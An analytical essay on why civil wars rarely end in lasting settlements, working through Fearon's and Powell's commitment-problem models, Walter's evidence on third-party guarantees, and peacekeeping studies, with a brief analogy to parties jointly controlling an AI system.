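# Third-party guarantees and power-sharing pacts after civil wars, and their equivalents for a jointly controlled AI

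## Why a side that will grow weaker may refuse to settle

When a government and an organised opponent inside the same state end a civil war by agreement, at least one of them usually has to demobilize, or disband its separate armed forces. It then depends on its former enemy to keep the terms. Political scientists have focused on two remedies for that dependence. A third-party guarantee is an outside power's promise to protect the parties, or to enforce the terms, while they carry out the settlement. A power-sharing pact gives named groups a share of political, military, territorial or economic power.

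Civil wars have rarely ended in lasting settlements. The political scientist Barbara Walter reported in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that 55 percent of interstate wars between 1940 and 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 20 percent of civil wars. Her civil-war figure comes from 41 wars, eight of which ended in a successful settlement. She counted a settlement as successful only if the treaty held for five years, so she recorded seven wars whose treaties soon collapsed (China, Greece and Vietnam among them) as victories for the eventual winner. Counting those seven as settlements would raise the share to 37 percent, still far below 55. The data stop in 1990, before the treaties in Mozambique, El Salvador and Bosnia.

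Enemies in civil wars could often agree on terms, but carrying them out was harder. By Walter's count, formal talks took place in 17 of the 41 wars, and in 94 percent of those the parties drafted at least a cease-fire.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value. If the two sides know roughly how a war would go, they could divide the prize to match the expected outcome without fighting, and share what the war would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that any account of war between rational opponents therefore has to explain what stops them from striking that bargain. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting fails because one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it.

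Fearon's example is Germany and Russia in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russian leaders might have liked to secure peace by promising restraint in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have pushed its interests there anyway, so the promise was hardly worth offering.

The same thing can happen between a government and a rebel group. Suppose they divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. In each period the government makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the rebels either accept it or go to war. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. If the rebels fight in the first period, they win with probability 0.6. If they settle, they must disarm, which lowers their probability of winning a war in the second period to 0.1.

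If the rebels fight now, they have a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 2 over the two periods. Their expected value is 1.2 minus the 0.1 they lose by fighting, or 1.1. The government's is 0.8 minus 0.1, or 0.7. Together they expect 1.8 out of a possible 2, because the war wastes 0.2.

In the second period, disarmed rebels who went back to war would expect 0.1 minus 0.1, or zero, so they will accept nothing from the government. The most the government can offer in compensation is the entire prize in the first period. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the rebels, and they fight because war is worth 1.1.

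| Outcome | Rebels | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Peace after disarming, at its best for the rebels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| A deal that somebody could enforce | 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 2.0 |

Any division worth between 1.1 and 1.3 to the rebels would suit both sides at least as well as war. One such deal gives the rebels the whole prize now and 0.2 in the second period. The government would gladly sign it. But when that period came, it would keep the 0.2 for itself, and the rebels know this before they sign.

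The result depends on the assumption that the government makes the offers. A second-period war would leave the government with 0.8, so it would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid one if the rebels could hold out for that much. Peace would then be worth up to 1.2 to the rebels, which is more than they would get from war. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses this higher limit in its general condition, which is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the prize after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting. Under that condition, war in the example becomes unavoidable only if the rebels' first-period chance of winning is above 0.65. At 0.7, fighting is worth 1.3 to them, which is more than they could get from any promise the government has reason to keep.

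Fearon's own model runs over infinitely many periods, with the rising side making the demands. Write $p_1$ for the rising side's chance of winning now, $p_2$ for its chance from the next period on, $c_B$ for the declining side's cost of war, and $\delta$ (between 0 and 1) for the weight each side puts on the next period relative to the present one. The declining side attacks at once if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2$$

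In words, the declining side fights when its coming decline is large relative to the damage it would suffer from a war. For very patient sides, the right-hand term shrinks towards zero, so almost any decline would lead to war. This seems too strong, and it results from weighing one-off damage against an endless stream of benefits. Powell instead lets war permanently destroy a fraction $d$ of the benefits. Very patient sides then fight when the shift in the odds, $\Delta$, satisfies $\Delta(1-d) > d$. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, the shift has to exceed about 11 percentage points.

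Fearon stresses that the declining side in this argument fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack. In the second period of the example, the disarmed rebels are left alive but get nothing. Rebels in actual civil wars often fear a massacre as well, which makes the second period worth less than nothing to them and strengthens the case for fighting on.

### Why good faith is not enough

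A government that wants to prove it is sincere usually sends a costly signal, an act that a party intending to cheat would lose too much by performing. But costly signals address a different cause of war, which Fearon calls private information. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their opponents do not, and they have reason to bluff, so their opponents have little reason to believe mere announcements. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it meant to fight.

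Walter takes public concessions and a readiness to accept supervision as evidence that parties entered talks in good faith, because such steps require them to give something up. She also expects an outside guarantor to show resolve at some risk to itself, for instance by stationing soldiers where any renewed attack would run into them.

The government in the two-period example has nothing to signal, because the rebels already know what it wants and how strong it will be. Even if its promises in the first period are sincere, it will face a disarmed opponent in the second and have the same reason to keep everything. It can improve its prospects only by changing that later situation, for example by disbanding some of its own best units. Fearon notes that a rising side can have an incentive to limit its new strength like this. Doing so works by raising the rebels' 0.1, regardless of what it may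 also reveal about the government's character.

Private information is also a poor explanation for long wars. Fearon argued in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others* (2004) that after a few years of fighting, each side usually has an accurate idea of the other's capabilities and resolve. Powell, drawing on that article, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Interstate wars between 1816 and 1985 averaged about fifteen months.

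### Disarming as part of the deal

States that make peace keep their armies. If the other side cheats, a state can retreat behind its own border and rely on its own forces, no worse off than before and perhaps with fresh supplies. Walter's central claim is that a civil war settlement removes this fallback. The parties agree to live under one government with one army, so they have to give up the separate forces, and often the territory, they could have used to enforce the agreement.

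Suppose the rebels in the example keep their army and their 0.6 chance of winning. A second-period war is then worth 0.5 to them, so the government has to offer them 0.5 in that period. If it also gives them 0.6 in the first period, they get the 1.1 they need to settle, and the government keeps 0.9 instead of the 0.7 it would get from war. No outsider has to enforce this deal. Even if the rebels kept only enough strength to win one time in five, they could get 0.1 in the second period, which would make the best available peace just as good for them as war.

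Walter thinks the parties could not make disarmament safe by doing it reciprocally and in small steps, for three reasons. First, any such plan still ends in full demobilization, so at some point each group becomes unable to defend itself, and an opponent need only wait until then. Second, groups that face annihilation will reject even small risks, so they may turn down a plan with a 95 percent chance of safety. Third, the new courts, police and ministries meant to protect everyone are untested and have former partisans on their staff.

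A related model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, supports Walter's point about the threshold. In it, two states bargain over territory that itself confers military strength. So long as each small concession shifts the odds only slightly, the weakening side keeps giving ground and never fights. War requires an abrupt shift in the odds, such as the loss of a mountain pass would cause. Walter's threshold is where disarmament produces such a shift. If disarmament weakened rebels only gradually, one would expect them to accept worse and worse terms without returning to war.

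### Two kinds of decline, and one side or both

In the example, the rebels grow weaker because they comply, but a side can also grow weaker whether or not it signs an agreement. *Civil War Termination* (2013) notes that a government may go back on its concessions either after the rebels disband or after it regains its strength. Fearon's 2004 article concentrates on the second case. A government weakened by a crisis may offer a region autonomy, but both sides expect the state to recover, and once it does, it no longer has a reason to honor the offer.

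The two cases can involve the same numbers and still need different remedies. Rebels who would weaken only by disarming lose nothing by waiting under a cease-fire, and a deal that leaves them some weapons may satisfy them. But if their chance of winning will fall to 0.1 anyway, for example because a foreign patron is about to cut off their money, they will lose leverage by waiting, and keeping their rifles won't restore it. They need terms that will still bind a much stronger government, or else they need to fight now.

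Writers also disagree about who grows weaker. Game Theory 101's *Exploitation and Civil War Settlements*, a short teaching summary, describes a one-sided case in which the rebels lay down their arms and the government, with nothing left to stop it, kills their leaders and returns to its old policies. *Enforcing Peace Agreements through Commitment Technologies* likewise models a single party that stands to gain from surprise warfare, agrees to peace and later breaks the agreement.

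Walter describes both sides as vulnerable. During the Nigerian civil war, the Ibo side refused a cease-fire because it feared a massacre, and the government refused because it expected the rebels to use the pause to re-arm. In the Rhodesian talks of the 1970s, the white government's leader, Ian Smith, insisted on white control of the army and police during the transition. The rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather his side control the army and Smith hold every seat in parliament than the reverse.

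Both sides cannot lose relative strength at once, but both can be vulnerable to a surprise attack. The closest formal model of this mutual vulnerability is Fearon's treatment of first-strike advantages. Suppose two sides contest a prize worth 1, and war costs each of them 0.1. If striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 0.2, the sum of the two costs, then under any division at least one side would gain from a surprise attack. The prospect of future dealings does little to prevent this, because the victim of a successful first strike may not survive to retaliate. Whether one side or both are vulnerable after a given war depends largely on whose army becomes the national one. If the government's does, the rebels are the declining side and reassurance has to go mainly to them, but both sides need it if their armies dissolve into a new force.

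### The rival explanations

Walter compared her account with four others, which explain whether wars settle by their costs, the divisibility of the stakes, ethnic or religious identity, and skilled mediation. Longer and deadlier wars settled more often, but among the 17 wars with talks, neither length nor death rate had any bearing on success. A military stalemate, her other measure of how costly victory would be, was the only rival factor that still predicted success after talks had begun. If indivisible stakes were the obstacle, wars over territory should settle more easily than wars over control of the state, but only one of seven separatist wars settled. Identity did not appear to make compromise harder, since three of 12 identity wars ended in settlement, compared with five of 29 others. Half of the successful settlements came about without a mediator.

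None of these was as closely associated with settlement as an outside guarantee was. But there were only eight settlements, so the weaker comparisons cannot rule much out. One more settled war on either side of the identity comparison would visibly change its figures.

Walter's own theory also has trouble explaining the separatist wars. Partition lets both sides keep their armies, so it should avoid the commitment problem altogether. She suggests that governments refuse it because giving up territory would invite challenges from other enemies, which is plausible but separate from her original explanation. Powell rejects indivisibility as an explanation for war on logical grounds. Two sides that cannot split a prize could draw lots for it at the same odds that war would give them and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser would have no reason to hand the prize over, so the obstacle is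 again a commitment problem.

Parties who pool control of an AI may have a similar fear. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies Fearon's reasoning to states that race to build advanced systems. Companies or states could instead jointly control one AI and set its objectives and use by agreement. Each would be a principal, a party whose interests the AI should serve. If a party gave up its own computing power or rival system to join, it might no longer be able to enforce the terms that had persuaded it to do so.

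## Third-party security guarantees and Walter's test of them

Rebels who cannot trust their government's promises may still agree to disarm if an outside power can enforce those promises. Walter counts an outside power's promise of protection as a guarantee even if it is only implicit. The guarantor's main job is to keep both sides alive until a new government and a new national army exist.

Outsiders also intervene in civil wars in ways that are easy to confuse with a security guarantee. A mediator carries messages, suggests terms and may press the parties to accept them, but has no obligation to them once they sign. Monitors count weapons and report violations without promising to act on what they find. A foreign army can impose peace on parties who would rather keep fighting. Walter thinks a guarantee cannot do that, because it makes settling safer but offers nothing to a side that prefers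 war to any settlement available. She admits that the distinction is less clear when the guarantor sends an enormous force, as Syria did with 30,000 soldiers in Lebanon in 1976.

Walter has also changed where she draws the line between guaranteeing and monitoring. In 1997 she expected unarmed observers to have little effect on either talks or implementation. In *Designing Transitions from Civil War* (1999), she argued that a third party has to enforce or verify demobilization. Missions that do little more than watch can count as verifying, which makes the theory harder to refute.

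### How reliable a guarantee has to be

In the two-period example, the rebels expect 1.1 from fighting now. Suppose a treaty offers them 0.6 of the prize in each period, and an outside power guarantees the second payment. If the guarantee fails, the disarmed rebels get nothing in the second period. Write $q$ for the probability that it holds. The rebels will sign only if

$$0.6 + 0.6q \ge 1.1$$

so $q$ has to be at least 5/6, or about 83 percent. This is a demanding standard, because the guarantor has to turn up and then also succeed. If the rebels put the chance of each at 90 percent, the guarantee is only 81 percent reliable and they keep fighting.

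This number depends on the terms of the treaty. If a treaty gave the rebels the whole prize now and 0.2 later, the total would still be 1.2, but they would accept it with a guarantee that holds half the time, because less of what they are owed depends on the guarantee.

The required $q$ also depends on what the rebels would have left after a failure. If that is worth $f$ to them, the original treaty requires $q \ge (0.5 - f)/(0.6 - f)$.

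| Rebels' position if the guarantee fails | Value to them ($f$) | Least reliable guarantee they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| A massacre, twice as bad as losing the whole prize for a period | −2 | 96% |
| Alive, with nothing | 0 | 83% |
| Forces that would win one war in five | 0.1 | 80% |
| Forces that would win half the time | 0.4 | 50% |
| Forces as strong as before the treaty | 0.5 | No guarantee needed |

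Walter thinks many groups would refuse a disarmament plan with a 95 percent chance of safety. The massacre case explains how that refusal could be reasonable.

### What makes a guarantor believable

An outside power may not keep its promise to intervene, because intervening is expensive and puts its soldiers at risk. Walter therefore sets three conditions for a credible guarantee. The guarantor needs a self-interest in keeping its word, such as an old colonial tie, an investment or an alliance. It needs enough force to punish whichever side breaks the treaty. It also has to show its resolve in advance. It can station so many troops that it would never have to send for more, or place a few at assembly areas, borders or munitions sites, where an attack would hit them. It can also get approval at home beforehand for further action.

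A guarantor needs a self-interest in the country, but a state with a stake there often favors one side, unlike the neutral peacekeeper people usually imagine. Walter found that most of the guarantors in her cases had some bias, and this did not seem to make them less effective. Bias towards an outnumbered side may even help. White Rhodesians, for example, seem to have felt safer because they thought Britain was on their side. A guarantor that favored the stronger side would presumably frighten the weaker one, though her few cases provide little evidence on this.

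She is more doubtful about multilateral bodies. Any wavering by a member state tells nervous combatants that the others may not act either.

### The 41 wars

To test the theory, Walter sorted the guarantees in her 41 wars by what the outside power had committed.

| Guarantee | Minimum requirement | Wars | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 35 | 2 (Colombia 1958, Yemen 1970) |
| Weak | A public promise during the talks by the guarantor's leader or direct emissary | 1 | 1 (Sudan 1972) |
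| Moderate | 500 soldiers, deployed before implementation | 3 | 3 (Dominican Republic 1965, Zimbabwe 1979, Nicaragua 1989) |
| Strong | 10,000 soldiers | 2 | 2 (Lebanon 1958 and 1976) |

Comparing six out of six with two out of 35 overstates the effect of a guarantee, because in 24 of the 35 wars without one, the parties never held formal talks and so had no treaty to guarantee. Among the 17 wars with talks, the comparison is six out of six with two out of 11.

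Even this comparison includes four wars in which the parties talked but never signed a political settlement. Walter's 1999 list has 13 wars with such a settlement, counting only agreements that addressed the aims of the war and not just a cease-fire or a foreign withdrawal. All six guaranteed settlements held, compared with two of the seven others. If guarantors had picked six of the 13 at random, the chance of picking only from the eight that held would have been about one in 60. This is still strong evidence of an association, but guarantors do not pick at random, and the calculation does not show why they chose the settlements they did.

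Walter tried a logit regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. The procedure could not handle the guarantee variable properly because no guaranteed settlement had failed, and she left the details out of the article. She published mostly one-factor correlations. The correlation between guarantees and settlement was 0.84 across all 41 wars and 0.78 across the 17 with talks. She checked rival explanations one at a time, and there are too few cases to do much more.

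With so few cases, the coding of each one matters. The factions in Chad signed an accord in August 1979 that promised a neutral force from Guinea, Benin and Congo to enforce the cease-fire. The force did not arrive on schedule, the new government collapsed by March 1980, and the war resumed. Walter counts Chad among the wars without a guarantee, yet she counts Sudan as guaranteed because of a promise from the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie that required no troops. The difference may be justified, for example by who made the promise and how publicly. But if Chad had a guarantee, the record among wars with talks becomes six successes out of seven with a guarantee and two out of ten without. Lebanon in 1976 is another doubtful case, since historians usually date the civil war there from 1975 to 1990.

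*External Intervention in Civil Wars* (2022), a doctoral thesis at King's College London, examines promises of safety in civil wars that began between 1940 and 2007. It uses two datasets, one that counts such a promise as a guarantee and one with a stricter definition. Promises were less effective than deployed forces with a mandate to intervene. This fits Walter's theory, but it suggests that her weak category shouldn't be grouped with the other two.

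### Two settlements without a guarantee

Colombia and Yemen settled their civil wars on their own, but Walter argues that they still support her theory because neither side in those wars could launch a surprise attack. In Colombia, small bands of armed peasants did most of the fighting, and the national army mostly stayed out. In Yemen, the Royalist rebels had no regular army and had to bargain with tribal sheikhs before each large operation. Once the leaders in each country agreed to compromise, they bought the loyalty of the generals or the tribes. They had no partisan armies to disband, so neither side had to go through a period of being defenseless.

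This explanation is sensible, but Walter offers it after the fact, for the two cases that needed explaining. A proper test would rate all 17 wars on how easily each side could have mounted a surprise attack, without looking at how the wars ended, and then check whether others with loose armies that could be bought also settled without outside help. Colombia's parties also gained security from a rigid pact that divided political posts equally and alternated the presidency.

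### Outside force and internal terms

In the six guaranteed settlements, the stronger the outside guarantee was, the less the treaty did to protect the parties, a pattern Walter had not set out to test. Lebanon's 1958 agreement, backed by about 14,000 American troops, provided for little more than a four-member coalition cabinet. Its 1976 agreement, backed by Syrian soldiers, dealt only with military and security matters. Sudan had the weakest guarantee and some of the most detailed terms, including southern self-government and an evenly divided southern command. The other three had extensive power sharing and moderate guarantees.

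The example gives a reason to expect this. Rebels who keep forces that would win half the time need only a guarantee that is 50 percent reliable, so a guarantor can commit less. But the causation could also run the other way, because the parties have less reason to argue over the details of a treaty if 30,000 foreign soldiers are already in the country. With six cases, it is hard to tell which came first.

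Walter doubts that internal terms can fully replace outside protection. During Nigeria's civil war, the government offered the Ibos an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas, but they still refused. The failed agreements in Chad and Uganda also contained specific power-sharing terms. But jobs and cabinet posts give a party little protection against an army if a deal fails, so these cases don't show that the parties would still have needed a guarantor if they had kept substantial forces of their own.

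### Did guarantors choose the easy cases?

Perhaps outside powers only guarantee settlements that would have held anyway. A government that would be risking its soldiers has good reason to prefer a war that is nearly over. If so, guarantees would correlate with peace without causing it.

Part of Walter's answer is that the parties behaved as if they needed protection. They often settled the political and economic questions first and then got stuck on security. If their deals would have held anyway, they should have signed as soon as they resolved their grievances. Sudan's rebels delayed signing until Haile Selassie personally guaranteed their safety, and the UNITA rebels in Angola refused to start demobilizing until 12,000 UN troops were in place. The theory is about what frightened parties will agree to, so their fears are relevant evidence even if exaggerated, though they don't prove that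 war would have resumed without a guarantor.

She also points to agreements that collapsed when the outsiders stayed away. If guarantors only backed agreements that would have succeeded anyway, it should not matter whether their troops arrived. In Chad, the factions formed a government of national unity and began to withdraw from the capital, but carried out nothing more after the neutral force failed to appear. Uganda's parties signed a peace accord in December 1985 and asked Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada for peacekeepers. Britain and Canada declined, Kenya and Tanzania never sent any, and the parties did not carry out the terms.

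Uganda is weaker evidence than it looks. Britain and Canada may have declined because they expected the accord to fail, in which case their absence was a result of its poor prospects. Chad is stronger evidence because the factions had begun to comply before the troops failed to arrive.

Her last reply is that guarantors would have needed some visible sign of where they were likely to succeed. In her data, they gave guarantees in short and long wars, in more and less bloody ones, and in wars where the parties had not always resolved the underlying issues. This rules out a crude version of the objection. But diplomats who have sat through months of talks know things about the leaders' intentions that no dataset records, and a comparison based on six guarantees would miss all but the largest differences.

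In a 2002 book, Walter extended the data to wars that began between 1940 and 1992 and divided the path to peace into three stages. The combatants first decide whether to negotiate, then whether to compromise on their goals, and finally whether to implement what they have signed. They held formal talks in 51 percent of the wars, and 62 percent of those talks produced a signed bargain. The combatants did not implement almost half of these bargains, so only about a third of negotiations ended in a successful settlement.

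Different factors mattered at different stages. The costs of war and the rebels' goals influenced whether the parties negotiated. Territorial goals, a military stalemate and mediation helped them reach a bargain. Guarantees and power-sharing pacts had the most influence on whether they signed and implemented it. These findings revise the 1997 results, in which neither mediation nor territorial goals seemed to matter. Both can help produce an agreement but have little visible effect on the final outcome, because so many agreements fail later.

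Dividing the process into stages also reduces the selection problem. Guarantors may wait until the parties have shown that they can agree, but agreement is a poor predictor of implementation. Walter found few significant links between guarantees or pacts and the other factors that might lead to peace. She did find some evidence that pacts were more common in long wars and where a third party had already intervened, so pacts and guarantees are not entirely independent.

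### Zimbabwe and Mozambique

The settlement in Zimbabwe, then called Rhodesia, shows how the parts of the theory are supposed to fit together. Under the Lancaster House Agreement of 1979, the white government accepted elections with one vote per adult in a country that was 97 percent black. The rebels, the Patriotic Front, had to gather their soldiers at known assembly points, where they were an easy target for the Rhodesian army and the South African troops already in the country.

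The Patriotic Front signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers and keep them in Rhodesia until a new government took office. Some of them lived in the assembly areas with the rebels. Robert Mugabe later called this "the really vital element", because it stopped the Rhodesian forces from attacking. The force was too small to defeat a determined assault, but anyone who attacked the rebels would also have had to kill British and Commonwealth soldiers.

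Both sides also got ways to escape if the guarantee failed. Many assembly points were close to the borders with Mozambique and Zambia and far from Rhodesian army bases. White settlers could keep British citizenship alongside their new one, and they kept control of the air force and a fifth of the seats in the lower house of parliament. An escape route makes a failed guarantee less disastrous, so the guarantee does not have to be as reliable.

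Many accounts credit the agreement to the skill of the British mediator, Lord Carrington, but Walter thinks it owed more to Britain's willingness to send soldiers. The two explanations are hard to separate because Britain supplied both the mediator and the troops. Mugabe's remark and the timing of the rebels' signature both favor her view, though he made the remark years later.

Mozambique's civil war shows in more detail the order in which the parties settled their disputes. The rebel movement RENAMO had demanded multiparty elections, and the governing party, FRELIMO, accepted them in December 1990, but the two sides did not sign a peace treaty until October 1992. In between, they argued mostly about what both called "guarantees". RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, wanted to know what would happen 24 hours after a cease-fire, and in August 1991 his side broke off the talks over who would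 run the elections.

By August 1992 Mozambique's government had accepted outside enforcement of the transition. Less than a month later, its leaders and RENAMO's agreed to form a new army with 15,000 soldiers from each side and to let RENAMO stay in the regions it held. They signed the peace treaty within weeks.

Observers have credited Mozambique's peace to a military stalemate, a drought, the loss of foreign aid and patient mediation. Walter replies that all of these were present years before the settlement. A drought in 1983 killed about 100,000 people without leading to a settlement. In a footnote, she mentions another possible explanation, payments to Dhlakama from British business interests. Because the UN's role and the merged army came so close together, we cannot tell how much either would have achieved alone.

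Neither side began to demobilize until UN troops arrived, and neither had fully disarmed by the elections of October 1994. FRELIMO won and refused to form a coalition, as RENAMO had feared. RENAMO then refused to give up authority in the five provinces it had won, but it did not go back to war. The UN had sent about 6,000 peacekeepers and kept them there through the elections. It had not insisted on complete disarmament, so RENAMO still had some means of protecting itself when FRELIMO refused a coalition.

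### Rwanda

Rwanda is the hardest case for the theory. The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel movement, invaded from Uganda in October 1990 and signed the Arusha Accords with the government in August 1993. Walter notes in a review of Bruce Jones's *Peacemaking in Rwanda* that the agreement had almost everything scholars associate with success. The Tanzanian mediators had a good reputation, the terms guaranteed both sides seats in the legislature and a fixed percentage of places in the army, and the UN offered to guarantee their security. By her count, the government received six of 22 government offices and the rebels five.

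On April 6, 1994, two missiles brought down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. The next day, Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers assigned to protect the prime minister. Stettenheim reports that Belgium then withdrew its contingent, the RPF resumed fighting on April 8, and the Security Council cut the UN mission from 2,500 to 270 on April 21. Between 800,000 and a million people died in the genocide.

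Rwanda had a guarantee, judging by troop numbers. The UN mission was five times Walter's minimum for a moderate guarantee and about twice the size of Britain's force in Zimbabwe. Adding Rwanda to her six successful cases would give six successes out of seven. Walter can answer that the UN's promise was never credible, but that answer could excuse any failure unless there was evidence beforehand that the promise was weak.

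The Security Council authorized the UN mission in Rwanda in October 1993, three days after American troops suffered heavy casualties in Somalia. According to War on the Rocks' *Beyond 'Do Something'*, the Council's permanent members immediately drew back from peacekeeping and made the mission much smaller and less well resourced than first planned. Anyone in Rwanda thinking of breaking the Arusha accords could have concluded that killing a few peacekeepers would make the rest leave. *The Arusha Negotiations, 1990–1994* (Dayal, 2021) examines how failures in Somalia and Burundi may have shaped the months before the genocide, and why the RPF had invited a UN mission at all.

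Soldiers in the line of attack deter only if attacking them would bring in more force. The British troops in Zimbabwe seem to have deterred attacks, while the deaths of the Belgian soldiers in Rwanda led to a withdrawal. The comparison also casts doubt on colonial ties as a sign of commitment, since Belgium had ruled Rwanda just as Britain had ruled Zimbabwe.

A stronger mission might not have solved the whole problem. Extremists around the president expected to lose their power and privileges under the accords, so they had a reason to act before the new institutions took over. The concessions that reassured the RPF weakened the extremists' position in the government. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents, blames both weak international support and the failure of the government and the RPF to carry out the terms. Walter also describes a guarantee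 to protect the adversaries, whereas most of the dead were civilians.

### Central America and the case for institutions

Peceny and Stanley, in *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* (2001), argue that a civil war can end without a forceful guarantee. They compare Nicaragua, El Salvador and Guatemala, whose wars ended in the same period. Nicaragua had the strongest security guarantees, including 800 armed Venezuelan paratroopers, but became the least stable of the three. El Salvador and Guatemala did better without any forceful guarantee. Peceny and Stanley credit the spread of liberal democratic norms and institutions among the former combatants, under international pressure and with international help. They argue that the parties' goals and views of each other changed, so they needed less protection.

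Three countries are too few to settle the question. Outsiders may have sent armed troops to Nicaragua because it was the most dangerous of the three, which would make a strong guarantee look harmful even if it helped. Nicaragua also counts as a success in Walter's data, since its settlement lasted five years. Being the "least stable" is not the same as returning to civil war, and a guarantee could get parties safely through demobilization without much improving the politics that followed.

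Two years before the critique, Walter gave reasons to doubt that new democratic institutions could reassure anyone in time. The winner of a first election may be able to ignore the rules, and a population tired of war may put up with a dictator. Groups that expect this will want fixed shares of power and some means of defending themselves, whatever the constitution promises. But she also thinks institutions matter far more than outside force in the long run, so her disagreement with Peceny and Stanley is mainly about the first few years.

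Walter disagrees most directly with Peceny and Stanley about El Salvador. She lists it among the settlements that confirm her theory, because the agreement provided for peacekeepers. They count it against her theory, because those peacekeepers were not there to use force. The case supports her 1999 wording, which allows that verification can be enough, but contradicts her 1997 claim that peacekeeping helps only when backed by a promise of force. Later studies of peacekeeping compare many more missions, including unarmed ones.

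## Peacekeepers after the signing: what they achieve and what happens when they leave

Walter had only six guaranteed settlements to study, partly because outsiders rarely tried to keep the peace inside a country during the Cold War. This changed with the UN mission to Namibia in 1989. Over the next decade, the UN, regional bodies and groups of states sent peacekeepers after 34 civil wars, compared with seven in the previous four decades. Researchers could then compare civil wars that were followed by a mission with those that were not.

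### Hard cases and easy cases

In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), Virginia Page Fortna examined 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars that began after 1944. She counted a peace as failed when the same parties went back to war, which had happened in 47 cases by the end of 1999.

In a simple comparison, war resumed in 39 percent of the cases with peacekeepers and 42 percent of those without. After the Cold War the gap was wider, 32 percent against 43 percent, but with 55 cases, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

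This comparison would be misleading if peacekeepers mostly went to especially easy or especially difficult places, so Fortna checked where they went. They deployed after 11 percent of the wars that one side had won, just over 60 percent of those that ended in a treaty, and more than 78 percent of those that ended in an informal truce. Victories usually produce a stable peace, so peacekeepers were skipping some of the easiest cases. They also deployed less often after treaties than after informal truces. This pattern counts against the objection that guarantors only back parties who have already decided to keep the peace. But her models explain at most about 45 percent of the variation in deployment, and the unexplained part would include the effect of anything diplomats privately knew about the leaders.

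She then estimated how peacekeepers change the risk of renewed war, holding ten other factors constant, including who won, the death toll, the length of the war and the country's level of development. A hazard ratio of 0.32 means that the risk at any given time is 68 percent lower than in a similar case without peacekeepers. These are her results for the years after 1989:

| Mission | Cases | War resumed | Hazard ratio while the mission is present | Hazard ratio if there was ever a mission |
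|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Observers, usually unarmed | 7 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Traditional, lightly armed | 8 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Multidimensional, with a large civilian staff | 7 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Enforcement, with a mandate to impose peace | 12 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| All missions | 34 | 11 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The overall effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The standard error for the 0.32 estimate gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.96, so the true reduction in risk could be anywhere from 4 to 89 percent. I wouldn't read much into the ranking of mission types, because those estimates come from models with 14 variables and at most 20 renewed wars. Traditional missions look very effective after the adjustments, but war resumed after three of the eight, close to the rate without peacekeepers.

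The last two columns differ in how they treat departures. In the first of the two, a peace that holds after peacekeepers leave counts as evidence against peacekeeping. In the other, it counts in peacekeeping's favor, and the estimated effect is larger. This suggests peace often survives the end of a mission, although Fortna's diagnostic tests indicate that the benefit fades over time, presumably as missions leave.

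Counting a war as a peacekeeping case if it ever had a mission can also make peacekeeping look more effective than it is, because a cease-fire may collapse before peacekeepers arrive and so be counted as a failure without them. Fortna lists Chad in 1979, where the promised force did not arrive on schedule, as a case without peacekeepers. She thinks her data understate the effect of peacekeeping overall, since they probably omit many short cease-fires that failed with no foreigners there to record them.

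### Do later studies agree?

Fortna adapted her data from Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis, who had ranked the missions differently in 2000. They asked whether peacebuilding had succeeded two years after a war, controlling for factors such as the war's death toll and number of factions. By Fortna's account, they found strong evidence that multidimensional missions helped, weaker evidence that observer and enforcement missions did, and no effect from traditional peacekeeping. Amitabh Dubey then applied duration methods to the same data and found no significant effect from any third-party peacekeeping. Fortna's estimate is also statistically insignificant when she pools the whole period since 1947, so part of the disagreement may come from mixing Cold War missions with later ones.

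Her later book reached a similar conclusion to the article. Craig (2007) reports in *Pay for Peace* that she found UN peacekeepers after the Cold War cut the chance of renewed fighting within five years by 50 to 80 percent.

In *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019) estimated how missions affect the chance that a conflict starts, escalates, continues or returns, then used those estimates to simulate the years 2001 to 2013. They conclude that if the UN had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates, there would have been up to two-thirds less major armed conflict than with no missions, and 150,000 fewer people would have died.

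A simulation like this assumes that the estimated effect would hold in wars where the UN never went. The PRIO article *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here's How We Tabulated This* lists the six major conflicts of 2013 as Afghanistan, Congo, Iraq, Nigeria, Syria and Pakistan, and predicts that missions could have contained four or five of them. But Fortna found that peacekeepers rarely go to states with large armies, and Pakistan, which has a large army, would have had to let them in. Controlling for the difficulty of a war reveals little about missions that no government would accept.

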